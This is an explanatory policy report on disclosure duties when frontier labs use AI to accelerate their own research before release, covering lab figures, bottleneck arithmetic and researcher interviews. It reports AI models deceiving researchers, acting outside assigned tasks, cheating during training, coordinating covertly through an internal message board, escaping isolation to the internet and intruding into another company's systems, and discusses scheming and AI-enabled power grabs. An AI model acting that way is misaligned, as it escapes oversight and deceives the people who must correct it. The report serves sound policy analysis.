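# Disclosure obligations when AI systems accelerate AI research inside a lab

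## What does it mean for AI to speed up AI research before a product exists?

The most capable AI models come from a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which lawmakers and researchers call frontier developers. These companies sell access to their models and also use them heavily themselves. Their engineers and scientists usually get a new model before any customer does, and they use it partly to build the next one. A disclosure obligation here is a legal duty to tell a regulator, an outside assessor or the public about that use. The open question is whether the duty should apply before there is a product to sell.

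A company's own use of its model is usually called internal deployment or internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes a model that is already on sale, if staff run a version of it with greater capabilities, more access or weaker safety filters. The wider definition fits the subject better because a company keeps using a model for research after releasing it to customers.

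### From training to release

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a training program adjusts step by step. The developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large collection, then on narrower material, such as example answers, ratings of the model's output, and programming exercises that software can mark. Training takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, called a snapshot, is a working model that staff can load and give tasks while training continues, though it may be weaker than the final version.

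Some snapshots lack the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Developers call these "helpful-only" models and keep them for testing, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used one in a trial of how much its model Claude Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. A lab's internal model can therefore be both earlier and more permissive than the one customers eventually use.

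Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an unusually well-documented example of what happens next. Anthropic published a system card for it, a long document on the model's abilities, test results and known faults. The card describes an alignment assessment (a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that Anthropic ran before internal deployment. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that this was a new 24-hour review and that it came before Anthropic let the model work more widely as an agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, writing a command, seeing the result and deciding on the next step, sometimes for hours.

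The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* reports that Anthropic then came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less frequent human interaction than it had given earlier models. It also reports rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. According to IST, the most concerning behaviour emerged only during this monitored use, after the 24-hour review. Testing therefore continued during internal use, and some of its most important results came while the model was doing real work.

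Finally, the lab decides whether and how to release the model. OpenAI sold GPT-4 to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said that it did not plan a general commercial release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. OpenAI said publicly that it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but that in internal testing it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

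### Where research fits into that life

A model can start doing research as soon as a snapshot of it is good enough to be useful, which may be well before training ends. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and counts any use of AI that accelerates this work as automation. This includes both an engineer using a coding assistant and many agents running experiments overnight. The report came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society.

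Toner and colleagues divide AI research roughly between the two main jobs behind it at most frontier developers, research engineer and research scientist. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, make training more efficient and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get the company's limited computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding.

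Models also help train other models. Much of today's training relies on an earlier model to filter training data, mark solutions to problems and rate answers during safety training, all jobs that once needed a person. One workshop participant, an employee of a frontier developer, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings where a future model attempts tasks and receives a score. The employee could not have built nearly so many alone. An unreleased model that does this kind of work affects its successor even if no customer ever uses it.

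AI systems have since taken on more of the research work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. How much this speeds up research is harder to establish, and the companies' own figures on it need a close reading.

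### How long the internal period lasts

For most models nobody outside the company knows. The known cases are few, and they do not all measure the same thing.

GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI before its public launch in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues take that figure from OpenAI's technical report and say the period covered both internal use and safety testing. An early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and outsiders know that date from the system card. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

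Delaney and colleagues think that the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4, but the example they offer, GPT-5's three weeks of safety testing, is weak evidence. Three weeks is how long METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access before release, and Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer. The trend may well be real, since OpenAI was releasing models within weeks of each other in September 2026. But a company can have several generations in progress at once, so frequent releases do not show how long each model had been in use inside the company beforehand.

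The length of the gap before release is also a poor measure of how much research a lab can do in it. In 2022 GPT-4 mainly answered prompts, and a researcher had to apply its answers by hand. Mythos Preview could run as an agent with broad permissions, so six weeks of using it may well produce more research than six months of using GPT-4.

### Why a rule tied to release misses this

Release is a natural point to regulate a product because it has a date, the company cannot hide it, and it is when the public is first exposed to the product's faults. A rule might, for example, require a developer to publish its safety tests when it releases a model. That would work reasonably well for a model that only customers use.

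A release report comes late for a model that does research. By 7 April, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks, and anything the model had contributed to code or experiments was already part of the company's other work. The report may also describe a different version from the one staff used, since an internal version can lack the public version's filters and may have access to training infrastructure that no customer's copy could reach. If a model is not released, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, no report is due. The Astra case became public anyway, but a release-based rule would not have required its disclosure.

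Companies may also start holding back more models. A model that speeds up AI research is valuable to rivals, so its developer might prefer to keep it. Delaney and colleagues and Stix and colleagues both raise this possibility, and Stix and colleagues suggest that some advanced systems may only ever be used inside the company. But companies also have a strong incentive to release models, which earn money only when customers can buy them, and the pace of releases in autumn 2026 does not look like hoarding. The argument for examining models earlier holds even if companies don't hoard them, because it requires only some weeks of serious use before release, which the Mythos Preview dates show.

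AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly warns that risks are emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". Laws in California, New York and the European Union already cover some internal use of AI, but they leave large gaps.

### Partial speed-up and the full loop

Much of the public alarm about AI research automation concerns its extreme form, recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. Definitions vary on how complete the loop has to be. AISI reserves the term for full automation that needs no human intervention, and Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, likewise defines it as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. By that standard, the automation that companies describe is still partial. According to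 an OpenAI employee cited by Scribner, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, but humans direct the experiments that the AI systems run.

The distinction matters because a partial speed-up has a ceiling. Computer scientists know the reason as Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI takes over a share *p* of the research work and does it *s* times faster, while people do the rest at the old pace. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

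1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only 5 times faster, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company.) The maximum speedup rises steeply as the human share shrinks, to 20 times when people do 5% of the work and 100 times when they do 1%. Full automation removes this particular limit.

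Other limits could remain. Toner and colleagues describe several ways automation might proceed, and only one ends in an explosion, where each improvement speeds up the next and the gains compound from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In another, AI does more and more of the research, but each further advance requires too much computing power or effort, and capabilities level off. Progress could also keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so that research moves fast but still depends on humans. The workshop's participants did not agree on which outcome is most likely. They also doubted that evidence would settle the question in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's data. When AI handles a task badly, one observer sees a lasting bottleneck and another sees a tooling problem that will soon be fixed.

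A disclosure rule is hard to tie to the start of automated AI research because there is no clear moment when it starts. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that this automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event, that in some sense it is already under way, and that nearly all of it will happen out of public view. A duty to report when recursive self-improvement begins would leave the company to decide when that was. A duty to report how much of the work AI does, and which decisions people still make, would at least produce information that can be compared from one period to the next.

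### Four choices in any disclosure duty

Disclosure proposals differ widely, but each must specify what a company reports, to whom, when, and who checks it.

A disclosure can simply state that an unreleased model is in use. It can also include test results, incidents, the permissions that agents have, or measures of automation, such as the size of the tasks that staff delegate and how often a person reviews the result. A report on risk need not cover research speed, so a company could describe its safeguards in detail without telling outsiders whether its research was going twice as fast as the year before.

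Disclosure is largely either public, so that anyone can read it, or confidential, so that it goes only to a regulator, a legislature or an outside assessor bound to secrecy. Anthropic's system card, for example, publicly gives the date on which Mythos Preview went into internal use. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex on a company's defences against its own employees, which would go only to regulators because a published version could show a malicious insider how to get around those defences. The two forms can also be combined. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier arrangement in which the government receives sensitive detail and everyone else receives a more general account.

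When a report falls due depends on its trigger. For Mythos Preview, a duty triggered by internal deployment would have applied on 24 February, one triggered by the end of the quarter would have applied five weeks later, on 31 March, and one triggered by the public announcement would have applied on 7 April. A capability result, such as a test score above some threshold, could trigger a report even earlier, because developers can test snapshots during training. Delaney and colleagues favour a new report whenever a company internally deploys a model that is substantially more capable or riskier than the last.

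Checking gets less attention than the other choices, and it may be the hardest to arrange. If nobody checks a report, readers have only the company's word for it. A government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, or a private assessor such as METR, which tested GPT-5, could test a model. But access to a model only lets an outsider find out what it can do. An assessor would need logs, computing records and conversations with staff to check claims about what the model has been doing inside the company, such as how many agents were running, on which projects and with whose approval.

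## How much do labs now reveal, and what do the figures show?

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. Most of the figures date from the summer of 2026, and they show agents doing a large and quickly growing amount of the work at both companies. The best outside estimate of how much the research itself has sped up covers only Anthropic, and puts its progress at roughly twice the pace of a year earlier.

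### OpenAI's report of September 2026

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

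The best-known figure from that report is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the staff's total working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the ratio amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and the total includes agents started by other agents. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours uses three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents produce anything useful.

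OpenAI also reports that, at the prices it charges outside customers, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, uses more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Use is therefore very uneven, and since 3.1 is a ratio of totals, the typical researcher probably has less agent time than that. "Researcher" here means everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

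OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. That category has grown since, along with technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remains a tiny fraction. But OpenAI measured the output in tokens, the word fragments that models produce, and a decision about what to try next may take only a sentence, so planning would look small even if agents did a fair amount of it.

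The success figures come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July, though OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have inflated the rates if agents also do worse on tasks that are hard to judge. Researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the last six months.

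Some of OpenAI's other evidence is indirect. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance has fallen at office hours that several teams held to help with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics".

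OpenAI has since used the 3.1 figure somewhat promotionally, citing it in a business essay as an example of how more capable models make more work worth doing. The investor Tomasz Tunguz interprets it as the cost of a second and third shift, not a threefold gain in productivity. His interpretation seems right, because the figure measures running time.

### Anthropic's figures

*When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, is Anthropic's main account of its own research. Its most quoted figure is that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction gives the comparison period as 2021–2025, which is a slightly different claim because output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a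 low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of long-postponed work. Without Claude the company would probably have lived with the errors, so the fixes shouldn't be counted as a nearly fiftyfold speed-up, even though they fit four years of work into a month.

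Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026. The 130 respondents estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

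Anthropic's internal tests measure ability more directly. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the 52-times figure is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

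Optimising code has a fixed goal and a clear score, which much of research lacks. To test models on less clear-cut research decisions, Anthropic took 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The judge preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But when Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows progress between models, but the 64% doesn't justify handing every decision to a model.

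Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which seriously limits what it shows about how much such projects speed up the company's real research.

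On 17 September 2026 Anthropic added a different kind of figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from zero in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. About 90% of the work involves "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction. The two shares must overlap, because they add up to more than 100%. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August.

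The share of work that AI leads is more informative than lines of code, because it describes who does what. But it still depends on how the company divides research into tasks and weights them. In Anthropic's case, a hundred small jobs that Claude leads could count for more than one decision about which model to train.

### What the other companies publish

Google discloses much less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. That figure covers a company with many products besides AI models, so it is weak evidence about research at Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI (the developer of Grok) and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to publish comparable figures.

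Google and Meta have shown outsiders more in private than in public. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes the access that both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the evaluators to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. So at least some of the missing information exists in a form that a company can share.

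| Company | What it volunteers in public about AI in its own research | Private access for METR, March–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent running time, spending, types of task, success and intervention | Yes |
| Anthropic | Code output, staff poll, internal tests, share of research that Claude leads, number of agents | Yes |
| Google | Share of new code that AI generates, across the company | Yes |
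| Meta | Nothing comparable known | Yes |
| xAI | Nothing comparable known | None known |
| Leading Chinese developers | Nothing comparable known | None known |

### Why busy agents do not give the speed of research

Most of these figures measure effort or the output of one kind of work. A lab's research goes faster only if the lab reaches better models sooner, and the stages that do not speed up limit that gain (Amdahl's law).

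Anthropic's code figure makes a convenient example. Suppose that coding and similar engineering make up 60% of a lab's research work, and suppose, generously, that eight times as much code means that this part goes eight times faster. The remaining 40% takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/8) = 1 / 0.475 ≈ 2.1.

Even if AI did the coding instantly, research would be only 2.5 times faster (1/0.4). The result depends heavily on the assumed 60% share. If the share is 40%, the same eightfold gain makes research about 1.5 times faster, and if it is 80%, about 3.3 times. The companies' figures do not show which share is most accurate, partly because the share changes as AI takes over new tasks.

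Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once its engineers were producing far more code, and that its staff now have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

Computing power is a different limit, because faster workers do not create more of it. Testing a research idea usually means training a model, often a small one, on chips that many teams share. If those chips are already fully in use, a researcher who prepares twice as many experiments must either wait longer for each result or run smaller experiments. A fixed supply of chips can therefore cancel much of the gain from faster coding, though agents can ease the limit by making training code more efficient or helping to choose better experiments.

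The record number of experiments at OpenAI is hard to interpret for the same reason. The company points out that its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so researchers might be running more experiments partly because they have more chips. OpenAI's data also contain a hint that chips are scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models increased and used about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

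An alternative to measuring effort is to measure the models that labs produce. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish one such measure, pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI released its trend, going back to GPT-3.5, in November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that labs rarely share this kind of data. Loss has the advantage of measuring a result rather than an activity, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

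Any measure of results also has two general weaknesses, which METR (2026) described in a July note on measuring AI's contribution to research. It shows an acceleration only after the lab has built the better model. Working out how much of the acceleration came from AI then requires subtracting the contributions of human researchers and extra computing power, which nobody outside the company can easily do. METR warns in the same note that individual accounts of what AI has contributed are biased towards successes, and this concern reasonably applies to the 800 fixes and the 97% project.

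### Outside estimates

Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate how much coding agents multiply a researcher's total output, including work other than coding. Under several standard economic models, the estimated multiplier from coding agents alone was always above 2. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, an assumption on which Anthropic hedges. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal view and notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate is also for a researcher's output, and limited computing power could keep the lab's progress from speeding up as much.

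METR later had much better evidence, because Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that AI's help explained much of the increase, so the speed-up due to AI alone is presumably somewhat less than twofold. Progress on vaguer tasks may have been slower. The estimate still deserves more weight than any figure derived from lines of code, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

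A doubling is well below the fourfold gain in the staff poll and the eightfold gain in code. The gap is about what we would expect from the bottleneck calculation. All three figures could be roughly right, since they measure different things.

Sceptics of a large effect tend to doubt the full loop of self-improvement, which is a separate question from whether AI speeds up research. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, named four conditions for models to build improved successors and said that all four remain unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). He could be correct even if a lab's research goes twice as fast with people still in charge. METR's review of Anthropic's earlier risk report made the related point that substantial acceleration could come before full automation.

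### What voluntary reporting leaves out

A company that reports voluntarily chooses what to measure and how to phrase it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was not false, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that the company thought it might already have passed a factor of two.

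Labs have incentives to report both large and small speed-ups. A large speed-up may impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. It can also support a call to slow the industry down, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made five days before the September figures appeared. A small speed-up reassures anyone who might want to regulate the company. These incentives don't show that either company distorted its figures, and both attach caveats that weaken their headline claims. But they are a reason to choose the measure before anyone knows the result.

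Companies also decide when to publish. The share of research that Claude leads rose from zero in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic did not publish the measure until 17 September. OpenAI published its mid-August figures about three weeks late. Even that delay matters, because OpenAI's agents went from running fewer hours than the staff worked to running three times as many in under three months. Anthropic has said that it will publish its September measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), which would at least make its own figures comparable over time.

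Comparing the companies is harder. Both report how often their agents succeed, but Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing corrections. By that standard, it put Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which a researcher stepped in, so the same performance would score higher at OpenAI. Both companies use an AI system to judge success. No one can compare OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays with Anthropic's 30,000 agents without knowing how long each of those agents runs and how many people work with them. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measures using a public method, and Chan and colleagues propose a standard set.

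Two companies publish detailed figures, and outsiders cannot tell whether the others have less automation or are just less willing to describe it. Even a company that discloses a lot can leave out what embarrasses it. Fortune (2026) reported that, just before OpenAI published its research figures, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident. OpenAI wrote in its research report that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. For now, it plans to continue doing so voluntarily while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information", and it decides for itself how to strike that balance.

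## Why would outsiders need to know before a release?

People who want earlier disclosure give four main reasons. Faster research leaves governments less time to prepare. A company's best internal models may become far more capable than its public ones without anyone noticing. A faulty internal model can damage the models it helps to build. A few insiders may come to control capabilities that nobody else knows exist. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Some of the best comes from the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

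### Less time to prepare

Governments react slowly to a new AI capability. Officials have to learn about it, someone has to build tests for it, and then banks, hospitals and software vendors have to strengthen their defences. Suppose this takes 12 months, and at today's pace labs will reach a dangerous level of skill in 18 months. The defences will be ready six months early. If AI doubles the speed of research, labs will reach that level in nine months, three months before the defences are ready.

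Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research worry that a company could accelerate very rapidly internally while the rest of society was still preparing for the models it could see. Preparations were already poor in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises from that spring and summer in which participants played out a loss of control at a frontier lab. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do at the time.

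A government with early figures on the pace of research could bring forward its own deadlines for building tests or hiring staff. Alan Chan and colleagues, who proposed a standard set of automation measures, also want to know whether AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up capabilities. A lab whose research doubles in speed is less worrying if its safeguards improve at the same rate.

The argument assumes that governments act on what they learn, and they have already had plenty of general warnings. Severin Field, a researcher who studies AI automation, notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a public statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". Another general warning would add little, because officials need dated figures they can plan around. Even so, six weeks' notice of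 a model like Mythos Preview is far too short to pass a law, but long enough for software vendors to start fixing flaws.

### A gap that outsiders cannot measure

Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025) that internal models may be well ahead of public ones, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The lead depends on how long a company holds a model back and how fast its models are improving. If the pace of improvement doubles, a six-week delay puts insiders as far ahead as a twelve-week delay used to. The gap would double without any change in release dates. If the company also began holding models back for six months, its staff would be ahead by what used to be a year of progress.

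If a lab's internal model were more capable than any public model, regulators who judge the risks by testing public models would be working from old information. If they knew about the gap, a body such as CAISI could ask to test the internal model, and a bank regulator could plan for stronger cyberattacks than any public model can carry out.

Outsiders have some view of the gap between internal and public models, since METR saw internal models at four companies in the spring of 2026. But those companies gave METR access voluntarily. Their need for revenue from new models also limits how long a gap can last. The incident that summer showed that a gap existed at OpenAI, which in its first statement described the unreleased model involved as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. One model is not enough to tell whether the gap is widening.

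### Faults that carry over into the next model

A model that helps train its successor can introduce flaws into it. If an internal model wrongly rates dishonest answers as good, the next model learns to give dishonest answers. If it leaves a subtle mistake in the code that filters training data, the mistake affects every later model trained on that data.

Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system for its research, or even to replace safety researchers. The system could then influence how the company trains later models, and gain access to more computing power as it took on more work. An intruder or a disloyal employee who tampered with an internal model could do similar damage, even if the model had no hidden goals.

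The public evidence covers only parts of this chain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Training then rewarded the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. OpenAI identified the trend only when it reviewed the records afterward. This is good evidence that a fault can grow during training without anyone stopping it, but it doesn't show a model passing the fault on to a successor.

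An outside assessor could ask for a record of which models had written code, produced data or rated answers for a new model. If a fault then came to light, the company and the assessor could trace where it might have spread. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the incident, but quarantining a model doesn't remove the work it has already contributed to other projects. Tracing a fault is also much easier before the company trains its next model, which it may well do before releasing the current one.

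### Capabilities in a few hands

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Anyone who attempts this today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plan. AI agents could do much of the work instead. If only a few executives or officials controlled the most capable models, and nobody else knew what those models could do, opponents would have no chance to prepare. Stix and colleagues likewise fear that undetected power inside a company could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

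This is the most speculative of the four arguments. It requires models far stronger than anyone else's, a group willing to misuse them, and enough secrecy to stop rivals and governments from responding. But the first sign of trouble might come too late to act on, so the lack of a past case is only mildly reassuring.

Knowing about a capability would let a legislature ask who can use it without the normal safeguards and whether anyone independent reviews the logs. It matters who receives the information, because a confidential report to a single agency only adds a few officials to the insiders. The American nuclear programme's record of concealed harm is a reason not to rely on insiders alone.

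### What 25 researchers thought

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these issues for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from non-profits and the rest of the industry.

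Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews they feared that society would adapt too slowly, and in six they raised concerns about the concentration of power.

Researchers disagreed more sharply about how likely the full loop was. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Lab staff had watched their own models improve faster than expected, which is a good reason to take their view seriously. But they also tend to have believed in the technology before they joined, and their companies benefit from bold predictions.

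Ten of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only four expected public release. The main reason for secrecy was to avoid helping competitors, and the main reason for release was the need for revenue. Three interviewees doubted that a lab could protect its lead for long, since staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. If they are right, a small group with private capabilities is less dangerous than it seems.

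The researchers also disagreed about red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. A precise limit, such as a test score, is easier to enforce but may have little to do with the real danger. Some preferred transparency for this reason. "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines," one told the interviewers. Other suggestions included more insight into internal deployment and keeping people meaningfully in charge of the research.

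It is less clear how widely the group shared this preference. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but in the body of the paper they count five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits, often without being asked directly. The smaller number is safer to use. The sample was also small and not random, one author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted some of the answers, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the percentages.

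Based on the interviews, Field recommends that Congress question company leaders under oath about self-improving AI, and that CAISI publish regular forecasts and hold anonymous interviews with lab researchers. The anonymous interviews seem particularly useful because the government could compare them with the companies' own reports.

### If the loop is slow or weak

Sixteen of the 25 researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and 20 rated the risk as severe. At least 11 must therefore have done both, so researchers who doubt an explosion evidently often worry about automated research too.

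The most common doubt was about computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Five researchers mentioned a shortage of good data. Many also thought that coming up with research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. One PhD student pointed out that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes it difficult to train a model to produce one. A researcher at a frontier company expected automation to arrive gradually, as Dean Ball does.

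If the sceptics are right, governments have more time and the gap between internal and public models stays smaller, so those two arguments for early disclosure are much weaker. The argument about faults still holds, because a model that misjudges its successor's answers does damage however fast research moves. Insiders could also still misuse an internal model, although a weaker model would give them less capability to misuse.

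Reports would help to settle the disagreement. Several quarters in which AI took on more tasks but research went no faster would be good evidence for the sceptics, and would weaken the case for stricter rules. This is a better reason for reporting than Field's, which is that preparation is a small burden if progress slows and could prevent a disaster if it doesn't. Compulsory reporting has real drawbacks, and Field's reasoning would justify almost any precaution against a sufficiently large harm.

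The trouble at OpenAI happened without anything like an intelligence explosion, so a sceptic could reasonably support a short report on how much research AI does, what its agents are allowed to access and what has gone wrong, while opposing an elaborate system built around such an explosion.

### OpenAI's agents, May to September 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. For many training tasks, it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's August account, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal software service on 12 May, and agents gradually turned the service into a message board. On 26 May, an agent got onto the internet.

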